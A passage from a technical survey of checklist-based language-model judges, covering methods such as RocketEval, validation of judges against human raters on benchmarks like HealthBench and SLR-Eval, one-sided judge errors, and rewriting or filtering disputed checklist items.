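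Dropping items also means that two texts may be scored on different questions, and dropping a heavily weighted item removes its weight from the denominator, so it is useful to report how many items were dropped. Judges may rarely decline to answer. In Rao and Callison-Burch's 2026 comparison, the three judges declined between 12 and 29 of the 5,003 questions when given them one at a time.

Repeating an item gives it extra weight that nobody chose, and a reader who sees only that every item counts equally won't notice. If the checklist asks about the vital item five times in different words, and the judge answers consistently, A scores 4/9 and B scores 7/9, the same as with a weight of 5. If the list instead has three versions of a minor item that A meets and B misses, A scores 6/7 and B scores 3/7.

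Deleting duplicate items solves the problem. Items that overlap only partly can share the weight of a single item, much as Dixit and Hosseini divided a criterion's points among its parts.

### RocketEval: a strong model writes, a small model answers

RocketEval divides the work between two models to reduce cost. GPT-4o writes five to ten yes-or-no questions based on a request and a reference response. A small model then answers each question separately for every response being evaluated. If the request is for the date 15 days after Christmas 2024, one question is whether the response includes "Jan 9 2025", so the small model doesn't have to work out the date.

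GPT-4o is prompted to avoid duplicate questions and to merge those that share a context. Merging can produce compound items. For example, one item for an engineering problem requires both the right formula and the right value.

Small models are often unsure, so RocketEval uses the probabilities of the two answers instead of a plain yes or no:

item score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

RocketEval scores each item by dividing the probability the model gives to yes by the combined probability of yes and no. If yes has a probability of 0.6 and no has 0.2, the item scores 0.75. The basic RocketEval score is the average over all items. Replacing the probabilities with plain yes-or-no answers lowered Llama-3-8B's agreement with people from 63.8% to 57.5% on pairs of responses that people had compared.

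The table compares RocketEval with other ways of using a judge. The second column gives the Spearman correlation between each method's ranking of 12 models on WildBench and their ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. The third shows how often each method agrees with people when comparing two answers. Guessing would agree about 33% of the time because ties are allowed. The last column gives the estimated cost of testing 1,000 models on WildBench at the prices of the time.

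| Judge and method | Ranking of models | Pairs of answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, analysis and score | 0.979 | 66.6% | $3,400 |
| Llama-3-8B, RocketEval | 0.979 | 63.8% | $71 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RocketEval | 0.965 | 57.9% | $28 |
| Gemma-2-2B, six fixed questions | 0.867 | 43.9% | not given |
| Gemma-2-2B, analysis and score | 0.818 | 37.9% | not given |

Wei and colleagues describe Gemma-2-2B's result as comparable to GPT-4o's, which is true for ranking models. The published Kendall correlations imply that GPT-4o ordered 63 of the 66 pairs of models correctly and Gemma-2-2B ordered 62. But the researchers chose models with clearly different ratings, which makes ranking easier. On pairs of answers, Gemma-2-2B was almost nine points behind GPT-4o, so it is a much weaker substitute when individual scores matter.

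The savings come from reusing the checklists. Writing them costs $2.87, so testing a single model costs about $2.90 with Gemma-2-2B and $3.40 with GPT-4o. The saving is also smaller when compared with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, which would cost $200 for 1,000 models.

### Fitting the weights to labeled data

If some responses already have scores from people or a strong model, RocketEval can learn how to combine the items. For each request, it fits a set of decision trees that predict the label from the item scores. It then mixes the prediction with the plain average:

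final score = (1 − α) × average item score + α × fitted score

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha. It is larger when the labels for that request are spread evenly over the scale. If all the labeled responses have the same score, α is 0 and only the average is used.

The engineering problem has seven items, so equal weights would be 0.143 each. The fitted weights were 0.296 and 0.272 for the items about two stress calculations, and 0.069 for the item about the cylinder's inner radius. Wei and colleagues explain that the radius is less critical and rarely wrong. The second reason alone can produce a low weight. If every labeled response gets the radius right, that item can't help predict the label, even though a wrong radius in a later response could spoil the whole solution.

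The weights also depend on who supplied the labels. For Arena-Hard, another collection of difficult requests, the labels were GPT-4o's scores for responses from ten models. Weights fitted to these scores reflect GPT-4o's preferences, which may differ from people's.

The fitted weights depend on the small judge as well as the request. With equal weights, Llama-3.2-1B's ranking on WildBench had a correlation of −0.357 with Chatbot Arena's, so it tended to rank worse models higher. Fitting the weights raised the correlation to 0.846, probably in part by correcting for the judge's systematic mistakes. Gemma-2-2B's correlation stayed at 0.965, and its agreement with people on pairs of answers fell slightly, from 57.9% to 57.3%. A new judge or request therefore requires a new fit, and a reasonably good judge may gain little from it.

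Fitted weights are easier to interpret when the graders added up points. In Autorubric's test on chemistry exams, the published data included the teaching assistants' total scores but not the points for each item. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated the points by regression, and most were close to whole numbers. For three of the four questions, the estimated points explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the totals.

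*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) supports RocketEval's division of labor. A strong model prepared a rubric once for each exam, and small judges using it gave the same scores as the most expensive ones. Without the rubric, scores rose and differed more between judges. Nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer, so the result may not apply to requests that have no official answer, such as the shop's apology.

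## Testing the scores against human judgement

A checklist with clear items, sensible weights and a consistent judge can still produce scores that careful readers would dispute. To check for this, researchers ask people to answer the same items about a sample of the texts, then compare their answers with the judge's.

### Setting up the comparison

Suppose a shop wants to score all its customer emails with a 20-item checklist. It first picks a sample that covers the whole range of quality. If every email is good, nearly all the answers are yes, and the test hardly shows whether the judge notices faults. If half are excellent and half are useless, even a poor judge can tell them apart. The sample therefore needs plenty of middling emails, preferably from the systems the shop will evaluate later.

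At least two people then answer every item independently. They need the same material as the judge, including any reference answer. They shouldn't see the judge's answers first, because people tend to accept answers they have already seen. With only one person, the shop couldn't tell whether a disagreement with the judge came from the judge's mistake, the person's mistake or an unclear item.

The next step is to measure how much the two people agree, using both raw agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance. A judge that matches them 85% of the time is much less reliable than a second person if they agree with each other 97% of the time, but if they agree only 85% of the time, the judge differs from them no more than they differ from each other.

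The shop then compares the judge with each person separately. Researchers often use the answers people agreed on after discussion instead, or leave out the items on which people disagreed. Both methods help find the judge's mistakes, but they remove many hard cases and individual slips, so the resulting figure isn't comparable with the agreement between two individuals.

The number of answers can also make a validation look more precise than it is. A judge that misreads one email may get five items wrong at once, so 1,200 answers about 60 emails contain less information than 1,200 answers about 1,200 emails. Margins of error should reflect the number of texts as well as the number of answers.

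Choosing the statistics before seeing the results also helps, because nobody can then pick the most flattering one. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that summarize clinical evidence, fixed in advance how it would compare its judges with physicians. It reports two other statistics alongside kappa because most answers are yes.

### Items, totals and rankings

A judge can agree with people on most items and still rank the texts wrongly. In this example, a person and three judges each answer ten items about three texts:

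| | Answers that match the person's | Text A | Text B | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Judge 1 | 27 of 30 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Judge 2 | 24 of 30 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Judge 3 | 28 of 30 | 7 | 8 | 4 |

Judge 1 wrongly accepts one item in every text, so its totals are all too high but its ranking is correct. Judge 2 makes two mistakes per text, but they cancel out and leave the totals correct. Judge 3 makes only two mistakes altogether, but one lowers text A's total and the other raises text B's, so it puts the wrong text first.

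The kind of agreement that matters depends on how people will use the score. Someone who wants to repair a text needs the right answers to individual checklist questions. A company that sends only emails scoring above a certain mark needs accurate totals, and a buyer choosing between two systems needs the right ranking.

### Two studies where judges match people

*SLR-Eval* (2026) includes an unusually complete comparison of checklist scores with human judgement. The paper tests whether AI agents can find and correct flaws in proposals for changing large software projects such as Linux and Python. The checklist for each proposal comes from the problems that the project's experts raised in public discussion. Three judge models each answer every item three times, and the median of the nine answers is the item's score.

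For the validation, the researchers chose two proposals from each of seven projects and two agents' responses to each proposal. Two reviewers answered all 852 items about these 28 responses, without seeing the agents' names, the judges' answers or each other's answers. They agreed on 89.6% of the items, with a kappa of 0.75. A single judge's answer agreed with a reviewer's 89.9% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.74.

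By this measure, a judge agrees with a person as much as another person does. Combining the nine answers raised agreement slightly, to 92.4% with one reviewer and 89.7% with the other. On the 763 items where the reviewers agreed with each other, the combined answer matched theirs 95.8% of the time, but that figure excludes the 89 items that people found hardest to settle.

When the judges made mistakes, they were almost always too strict, which the agreement rate alone wouldn't show. The two reviewers marked 27.7% and 32.3% of the items as satisfied, while the combined judges marked only 22.4%. In all 32 cases where the judges contradicted both reviewers, they withheld credit that the reviewers had given. Based on the published percentages, about 211 items were accepted by both reviewers, and the judges rejected about 15% of these.

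The judges' total scores had correlations of 0.88 and 0.87 with the reviewers' totals. The judges ranked the two agents in the same order as one reviewer on 12 of the 14 proposals and as the other on 11, compared with about seven expected by chance. Although they agreed with the reviewers on nine items out of ten, they still reversed two or three of the rankings.

In *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of financial reports, language-model judges agreed with financial analysts more often than the analysts agreed with each other. Three analysts, each with about ten years of experience, and three models answered 4,052 yes-or-no items. Two analysts agreed 81.1% of the time on average (kappa 0.62), and an analyst and a model agreed 84.8% of the time (kappa 0.69).

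This can happen if the judges make fewer random mistakes than the analysts. Suppose every item has one right answer, each analyst gets 90% right, each judge gets 94% right, and their mistakes are independent. Two analysts then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and an analyst and a judge agree about 85% of the time (0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.06). These figures are close to the real ones.

Another possible explanation is that the analysts disagree because they interpret the items differently. A judge that follows the most common interpretation would then agree with each of them fairly often, even if the less common one is better. Language models also wrote the items, which may favor language-model judges. So the result supports using these judges for this checklist, but it doesn't show that they understand financial reports better than analysts do.

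Luan and colleagues also report 98.7% agreement between the three analysts and the three judges on items where each group was unanimous, but those are only 71% of the items. Across all 4,052 items, the majority answers of the two groups agree 90.4% of the time.

### A judge with a rubric and without one

Neither study shows how much the checklist contributes, because the judges always had it. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without a rubric. AI agents and finance professionals built spreadsheets for tasks such as valuing a company or planning an acquisition. Experts wrote a detailed rubric for each type of spreadsheet, and people used these rubrics to grade the work on ten tasks.

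The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.627 with the human grades when it used the rubric and 0.204 when it did not. The difference is large, but the two conditions differed in more than the presence of a rubric. The judge without one received short instructions from somebody with no financial expertise and gave a single mark from 0 to 100, whereas the judge with the rubric worked through the categories one at a time. A short set of instructions from an expert might have recovered part of the difference.

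The rubric awards points by level of quality, such as 50, 20, 10 or 5 points for how well the spreadsheet identifies its sources, so it isn't a checklist in this report's sense either. Both correlations have wide margins of error because they are based on ten tasks, with at most three spreadsheets per task.

Even with the rubric, the judge was far from able to replace a human grader. The human graders' scores correlated at 0.965 with a lead expert's, although an analyst supervised the grading and checked the score sheets, which probably raised that figure. The judge also consistently overrated the agents' spreadsheets, which its correlation of 0.627 doesn't reflect. People gave GPT-5.4's work an average of 70.9% on the ten tasks, while the judge gave it 87.5% on the full set of 25. The different tasks may explain part of this gap, but Krumdick and colleagues found the same tendency on the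 tasks that people had graded.

### HealthBench and disagreement between physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench has become a common test of such judges because it includes tens of thousands of physicians' answers. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports a median of 11 criteria per conversation.

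*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion states one specific expectation and carries positive or negative points, and that the grader decides only whether the response meets it.

Physicians wrote most HealthBench criteria to fit a single conversation, but 34 *consensus criteria* apply to many conversations. One is whether the response sends the user to emergency care when necessary. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, and 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria (85%) were specific to one conversation.

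OpenAI tested its grader, GPT-4.1, only on the consensus criteria. Physicians judged whether responses met these criteria in 29,511 cases, each a combination of one conversation, one response and one criterion. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' judgements. *Does the Citation Matter?* later repeated the test and got 0.707.

Raw agreement would be misleading here. Physicians marked 77% of the answers "met", so a grader that always chose "met" would agree with a physician 77% of the time, about as often as two physicians agree with each other. Macro F1 gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, so the same grader would score only about 0.44.

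Researchers have since compared other judges with the same physicians. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B reached a macro F1 of 0.698, while the physicians reached 0.672 against each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports the opposite order for a sample of 52 of the English conversations, where the judges reached at most 0.674 and the physicians 0.728. A judge can therefore appear slightly better or worse than a physician depending on the sample, but the two are usually close.

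This doesn't show how well the judges handle the conversation-specific criteria, which make up most of the test. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on those criteria but stricter on the consensus criteria, where it gave the same model a score 6.4 points lower. A correction based on the consensus criteria would have moved Gemma's conversation-specific scores further from GPT-4.1's.

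In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians gave the same answer on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51, but their total scores for the same response differed by 0.235 on average over 78 cases. Each case had only about 12 items, so one disagreement about an item with many points could change the total considerably.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, tried to find out why physicians disagree. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Nearly all cases had exactly two physicians, and 77% of answers were "met", so this corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.36.

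Differences in how strict the physicians were explain very little of the disagreement. Differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the answers, and removing the answers of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Vague criteria that require a value judgment produced more disagreement, but their wording explained only about 1% of it.

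Physicians disagreed more often when the conversation left out relevant details or was ambiguous, in 28.0% of cases compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. When medicine had no settled answer, the rate was 13.4%, practically the same as with no uncertainty. One possible reason is that physicians can agree that a response should admit uncertainty, but differ on what to assume about a patient whose symptoms are only partly described.

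This suggests that adding details to the conversations would help more than finding physicians who specialize in the subject. But it wouldn't remove most of the disagreement, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation between cases. Physicians also disagreed most about borderline responses. This follows partly from how Borgohain and Mariathas measured a response's quality, which was by how many of the same physicians had accepted it.

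They attribute 81.8% of the variation in the answers to the particular case and conclude that much of the limit on agreement is built into the task. But the 81.8% includes real differences between responses as well as disagreement. If one response clearly meets a criterion and another clearly doesn't, both physicians can agree on both, and the difference still adds to the 81.8%. A rough calculation from the disagreement rate suggests that disagreement accounts for about 60% of the variation.

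No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of their disagreement comes from lasting differences of opinion and how much from one person answering differently on different days. Extra graders could average out the day-to-day variation. Until somebody measures that variation, the current agreement between physicians is a useful standard for judges, but a better procedure might raise it.

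### Mistakes in one direction

When the right answers are known, a judge's two kinds of mistake can be measured separately rather than combined in a single error rate. The *false-accept rate* is the share of absent elements that the judge marks as present, and the *false-reject rate* is the share of present elements that it marks as absent.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) measured both rates without human graders. Zhu wrote ten statements for each of 15 science questions and built 210 short answers from random selections of them, so the correct verdict on every item was known in advance. Zhu replaced many of the missing statements with sentences on the same topic that made different claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided which of the ten statements each answer contained.

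The judge was wrong on 4.7% of the items in the 180 answers with usable results. It accepted 10.4% of the absent statements but rejected only 0.1% of the present ones. The average score after these mistakes is:

expected score = share present × (1 − false-reject rate) + share absent × false-accept rate

On a checklist with 20 equally weighted items, the same rates would have this effect:

| Elements present | True score | Wrongly accepted, on average | Wrongly rejected, on average | Expected score |
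|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

The weaker text's score rises more because the text is missing more elements that the judge can mistakenly mark as present. This shrinks the gap between the two texts' scores from 0.40 to about 0.36. If the shop sends every email that scores at least 0.55, some emails with only half the required elements will now pass.

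A strict judge also shrinks the gap, but mostly by lowering the better text's score. The judges in *SLR-Eval* rejected about 15% of the items that both reviewers had accepted and never accepted one that both had rejected. At these rates, a true score of 0.50 on the same 20-item checklist would become about 0.42, and a true score of 0.90 would become about 0.76.

If the judge's error rates are the same for every text, the average scores stay in the right order, and someone who knows the rates can correct the scores. The rates are unlikely to be exactly the same, however. A lenient judge is more likely to give credit wrongly when a system writes many sentences close to the required point without making it than when a system leaves the point out. The first system's scores would therefore rise more, and the ranking could change.

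Zhu's rates are also uncertain. The plausible range for false accepts is 5.5% to 15.5%, and the artificial answers contained many deliberately misleading sentences, which may be less common in ordinary texts. The study shows how one-sided a judge's mistakes can be, but anyone using another judge or checklist has to measure the rates again.

Zhu recommends reporting both rates for each item as well as for the whole list. Five of the 130 items in the scored answers accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 mistakes, so rewriting a few items could remove a good part of the error.

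Statistics that need no correct answers cannot replace checking the judge's answers against correct ones. KR-20, for example, measures how consistently the items on a checklist separate better texts from worse ones. It was 0.522 for the judge's answers and 0.523 for the correct ones, so it did not reveal the judge's mistakes. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the texts differed in quality. A high value may just mean that the sample contained both very good and very bad texts.

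### Revising the checklist where people and models disagree

Disagreement can also point to a badly written item. Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) used it to revise a 21-item checklist in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*. The checklist assesses how fully published research papers report a statistical method that groups people by how they change over time. It is not meant for generated text, but it has the same yes-or-no format.

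Five models answered the original items for 38 studies of post-traumatic stress, and the researchers compared their answers with an existing set of expert answers. Average agreement on single items ranged from about 10% to nearly 100%. The researchers then looked for the reasons behind the worst results and consulted eight experts on the new wording:

| Original item | Why the answers differed | Revision |
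|---|---|---|
| Does the paper report the number of cases per group for all models tested? | The judges said yes if the paper did so for some models | Separate items for the final model and for all models |
| Does it include information about the distribution of the variables? | The judges accepted basic descriptive statistics, but people expected tests of the distribution | Examples of suitable tests added |
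| Does it include plots of the average trajectories for each model? | The judges accepted a single plot | Item removed |

The first item said "all models tested", which was clear enough, but the judges had failed to check all of them. Although splitting the item makes it easier to answer, the judges' carelessness caused the disagreement at least as much as the wording did.

After the revision, kappa for the five models and the expert together rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on the same studies. Kappa with the revised checklist was also about 0.60 on two other subjects, but the researchers had no results from the original version for comparison.

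Better wording probably explains only part of the rise. The researchers removed four difficult items, which would raise average agreement even if nothing else changed. For the post-traumatic stress studies, they also matched the old answers to the new wording where they could, rather than asking the experts to answer the new items. A fair test would apply both versions to new papers and collect new human answers for each.

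GPT-5 mini's agreement with the expert on individual items rose from a kappa of 0.52 to 0.73, but the correlation between its ranking of the studies and the expert's fell from 0.63 to 0.41. For the other four models, both figures rose. Someone who used GPT-5 mini to pick out the best-reported studies might therefore have done better with the original checklist.

Removing every item that causes disagreement can change what the checklist measures. Furuhashi and colleagues found that many items that lowered agreement with human judgement were reasonable questions. An item that models answer badly may still cover something essential, and a person can answer it instead.

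Luan and colleagues went further and selected items automatically, based on agreement between judges. Of 14,450 candidates, they kept the 3,687 on which all three judges agreed for each of ten reports. They then removed 1,087 items that had the same answer for every report, nearly always yes. Removing these items left the ranking of ten systems unchanged but widened the gap between the best and worst from 25.6 to 36.4 percentage points.

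That makes differences easier to see, but the final scores no longer measure a report's overall quality, since the list leaves out requirements that all the reports met. Luan and colleagues also point out that an incorrect item can survive both steps because the judges all misunderstand it in the same way.

### How often researchers check their judges

Most published studies that use a judge do not compare its judgments with people's. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from papers at four major language technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 3,334 papers on the 30 most common text generation tasks, 679 used a judge, with or without a checklist, and only 254 of those (37%) compared it with human judgments.

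Yang and colleagues also describe this as under 8% of all the papers, but that figure includes the many papers that used no judge and so had nothing to validate. The share of papers with a judge rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. In 2025, 16% of all papers, or about 35% of those with a judge, reported a comparison with people, so validation has not become more common among the latter as judges have spread.

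Another 179 papers used both a judge and human evaluation but did not compare them. In about three quarters of these, the judge and the human evaluators measured at least one of the same qualities, so a comparison would have taken little extra work.

The counts are approximate. When researchers checked 90 papers by hand, they agreed with the model 89% of the time on whether a paper contained a comparison. Yang and colleagues based their actual results on 70 papers that people had read. Judges agreed with people moderately well on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were about 0.4 or lower. A study that reports only a good correlation for overall quality therefore gives little assurance about its scores for individual qualities.

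Yang and colleagues recommend testing the judge on a public collection of human ratings if one already covers the quality in question, and otherwise having people rate a sample for each criterion. A public collection will rarely contain the same items as a checklist written anew for each request, so the evaluator usually has to collect at least some of the human answers.

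## Testing whether the scores agree with each other

Two comparisons of judges' scores can help test a checklist without the slow work of collecting human answers. First, if two judges score the same emails for politeness, their scores should agree, because otherwise an email's score depends on the choice of judge. Second, if one judge scores the emails for both politeness and clarity, the two sets of scores should differ somewhat. If they hardly differ, the judge may just be giving its general impression twice.

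Two checklists for the same quality should also agree with each other, but they don't always. For example, the correlation between human QAPyramid and ACU scores was 0.435.

### Rewriting the criteria that judges dispute

When judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may allow more than one reading. Clearer wording should then make the judges agree more with each other, and perhaps with people. Han and Kim tested both ideas in *Agreement Without Alignment*, using 400 SummEval summaries, 1,000 HealthBench verdicts and 360 Topical-Chat replies. Their five judges were three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

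An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each dimension's rubric into smaller criteria, except for HealthBench, which already has 34 separate ones. The five judges then marked every criterion as pass, fail or not applicable on a fifth of the texts, and Han and Kim counted how often each of the ten pairs of judges disagreed about each criterion. The editor then rewrote the most disputed criteria, up to five per dimension and never more than half. It received the texts the judges had disagreed on and the judges' reasons, but no human labels.

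As a control, the editor also rewrote an equal number of the other criteria under the same instructions, to check whether any rewriting that adds detail would raise agreement. The judges then scored the remaining texts with each version of the rubric. They gave one mark per dimension, whereas CheckEval uses a separate answer to each criterion.

The table shows the changes after the editor rewrote the disputed criteria. Agreement with people is Kendall's τ for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's ρ for Topical-Chat:

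| Dataset | Alpha between judges, compared with the original rubric | Alpha between judges, compared with the control | Agreement with people, compared with the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| Topical-Chat | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

Han and Kim decided in advance to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and clearly different from zero. Only the change on SummEval met this standard. Rewriting the other criteria on SummEval left alpha almost unchanged, so it mattered which criteria the editor rewrote. Agreement with the experts didn't detectably change. The plausible range for that change, from −0.037 to +0.021, rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

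The results on the other datasets may be weak because the editor changed only five of the 34 HealthBench criteria, which affected 15% of the verdicts, and because the judges already agreed well on several Topical-Chat qualities.

Agreement between judges can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose experts accept "from early spring" as a date for the closure of a bridge. Three of five judges also accept it, so four of the ten pairs of judges agree and the majority matches the experts. If the editor then rewrites the criterion to require an exact date, all five judges reject the phrase. All ten pairs now agree, but every judge contradicts the experts.

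Without human labels, the editor has no evidence of which reading the experts intended, and it may sometimes have chosen the wrong one. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after the editor rewrote the disputed criteria than after it rewrote the others, though each difference could be due to chance. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, and a few human labels to decide what those criteria should mean.

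The editor and three of the judges are Claude models, so the edits may favor wording that Claude models interpret in the same way. But agreement also rose among the three small judges from different companies, from a kappa of 0.578 to 0.654, so the shared model family probably doesn't fully explain the increase. Not every judge became more consistent with itself. When GPT-6 Luna scored the same SummEval summaries again, its marks differed in 25% of comparisons under the original rubric and 21% under the rewritten one. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figure rose from 9% to 11%.

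Listing the smaller criteria without rewriting them had slightly lowered agreement on SummEval, so the gain came from the rewriting. Even with G-Eval's prompts, the five judges agreed far more than the twelve older judges in CheckEval's tests. Their alpha was 0.541, compared with 0.09 for the older judges, though the two studies calculated alpha differently. The panels also differ in more than age, since three of Han and Kim's five judges come from one model family, while Lee and colleagues included many small models from several families. A fair comparison would need both panels to score the same summaries, with agreement calculated the same way.

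### Dropping the items that judges dispute

A simpler response to a disputed item is to remove it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, estimate how consistently judges can apply each item:

measurability = (texts on which all judges agree + 1) / (all texts + 2)

If three judges agree on 13 of 15 texts for one item, its measurability is 14/17, or 0.82. If they agree on 12 for another, its measurability is 13/17, or 0.76. A threshold of 0.80, the strictest that Chen, Sun and colleagues tried, keeps the first item and removes the second. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator makes the estimate cautious when there are few texts. An item tested on one text gets only 2/3 even if all the judges agree.

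Their method replaces the stricter rule of *FinResearchBench II*, which kept an item only if all three judges agreed on every one of ten reports. That rule discards many good items by chance. Suppose each judge makes a random mistake on 5% of its answers. All three then agree on a single report 86% of the time (0.95³ + 0.05³), but on all ten reports only 21% of the time. The rule would discard about four fifths of the items, even if the judges understood them all.

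On JudgmentBench, a collection of legal tasks with human labels, filtering raised the kappa between the judges' majority answers and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. This seems to conflict with Han and Kim's result because the two studies made different comparisons. Han and Kim compared scores for the same texts and dimensions before and after the rewriting, whereas Chen, Sun and colleagues compared the full list of items with a shorter one. Removing the hardest items can raise agreement even if the judges get no better at answering the rest.

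The answers to the remaining items deserve more trust, but those items cover less of the task. On two groups of financial tasks, the filter kept only 286 of 624 items and 81 of 195. If the removed items tested something essential, the score no longer reflects it.

Agreement between judges was also a poor guide to whether they had scored a single item correctly. On JudgmentBench, an item's measurability correlated at only 0.127 with agreement with the human labels. The correlations were 0.589 and 0.558 on the financial tasks, but there the standard came from language models. The judges on JudgmentBench were also too lenient, answering yes 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% in the human labels. Filtering can't remove mistakes that all the judges share. It also needs at least three judges, and Chen, Sun and colleagues saw no gain on HealthBench, where they had two.

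### When judges share an opinion that people don't

To see whether agreement between judges means anything, we also need to know how well people agree. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The questions concerned health, finance and everyday life. The table gives the average correlation for each kind of pair:

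| Quality | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, judges agreed with each other about as well as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. Measuring only the agreement among judges would therefore have made them seem as reliable as human raters. The gap was smaller for task quality, which is closest to a checklist item because it covers requirements that a rater can verify. This is only one quality in one collection, but it is consistent with FLASK's finding that judges matched people best on logical correctness.

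Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem, because averaging removes only the errors that they don't share. If every pair of judges has the same correlation, the average score of a very large panel would have this correlation with one person:

correlation between a judge and a person / √(correlation between two judges)

For linguistic acceptability, this is 0.207/√0.356, or about 0.35, roughly what a single human rater achieves. A very large panel of people would reach 0.357/√0.357, or about 0.60.

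The same study shows how easily a comparison can make judges look better than they are. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges with the average of three people, the correlation for task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519. This is higher than the 0.474 between two people, but only because an average contains less random error and is easier to match. A fair test compares both the judge and a person with the same target.

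Correlations also don't measure differences in strictness. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve LLM judges marked 977 Portuguese exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human marks were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the strictest averaged 189 points below. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the marks on the same essays by 133 points.

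Differences in the judges' strictness accounted for 16.7% of the variation in their marks, and disagreement about particular essays for another 14.3%. An evaluator can correct for strictness by having people mark some of the essays and subtracting each judge's average error. Doing this with 100 essays reduced the typical error on the others from 191 to 160 points. No fixed correction can remove the disagreements about particular essays.

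### Judges that confuse one quality with another

The other comparison is between the scores that one judge gives for different dimensions of quality. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) noticed two problems with GPT-3.5's scores on SummEval. For some dimensions, its scores matched human scores for a different dimension better than human scores for the intended one. Its scores for the four dimensions were also mostly more strongly correlated with each other than the human scores were.

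They then tested this by having GPT-4 make 18 altered versions of each of 1,000 good texts, with every change meant to damage particular qualities. For example, misspelling words should lower the score for grammaticality but not for faithfulness to the source. With the most detailed definitions of the qualities, human annotators agreed with 94.4% of these expectations.

The judges scored each text before and after the damage, one quality at a time. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell for five kinds of damage:

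| Damage | Grammaticality | Coherence | No contradiction of the source | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Added details that the source lacks | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A deleted sentence | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

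Changing a fact lowered the score for grammaticality by 2.78 points, although the sentences were still grammatical. In one example, a man thinks other brands are better than Apple, but the changed text says he thinks Apple is the best. The lower score for informativeness is easier to defend, since the false claim replaces a true one.

GPT-3.5's coherence score also dropped too little when the sentences were in the wrong order. It fell by only 0.15, compared with 2.91 for a false fact, so it depended more on whether the text was true than on how well it was organized.

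GPT-4 detected more of the relevant damage, but irrelevant damage also affected its scores more. Prometheus, an open model trained specifically for evaluation, did worst at both. Hu and colleagues tried telling the judges to consider only the given quality, to list the relevant faults first, or to check their own verdicts, but none of these helped reliably. Bad grammar and contradictions strongly affected the judges' scores even when the prompt named no quality, so the judges seem to have evaluated any text this way by default.

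These judges are now several generations old, but the test is still useful because it needs no human scores. Someone with a new checklist can damage a few good texts in known ways and see which answers change.

### How many separate scores there really are

If a judge's scores for four dimensions nearly always rise and fall together, they contain little more information than one score. A formula from statistics puts a number on this. If k scores have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of r, then

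effective number of independent scores = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averaging k independent scores divides the variance by k. If the scores are correlated, the variance is divided by a smaller number, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two scores. Four dimensions therefore count as 4/3.7, or about 1.1, independent scores when the correlation is 0.9, and as 4/1.9, or about 2.1, when it is 0.3.

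The formula also applies to checklist items. If the answers to 35 fluency questions had an average correlation of 0.3, they would count as about three independent answers. That may be one reason CheckEval lost so little when Lee and colleagues cut its lists to the seed questions.

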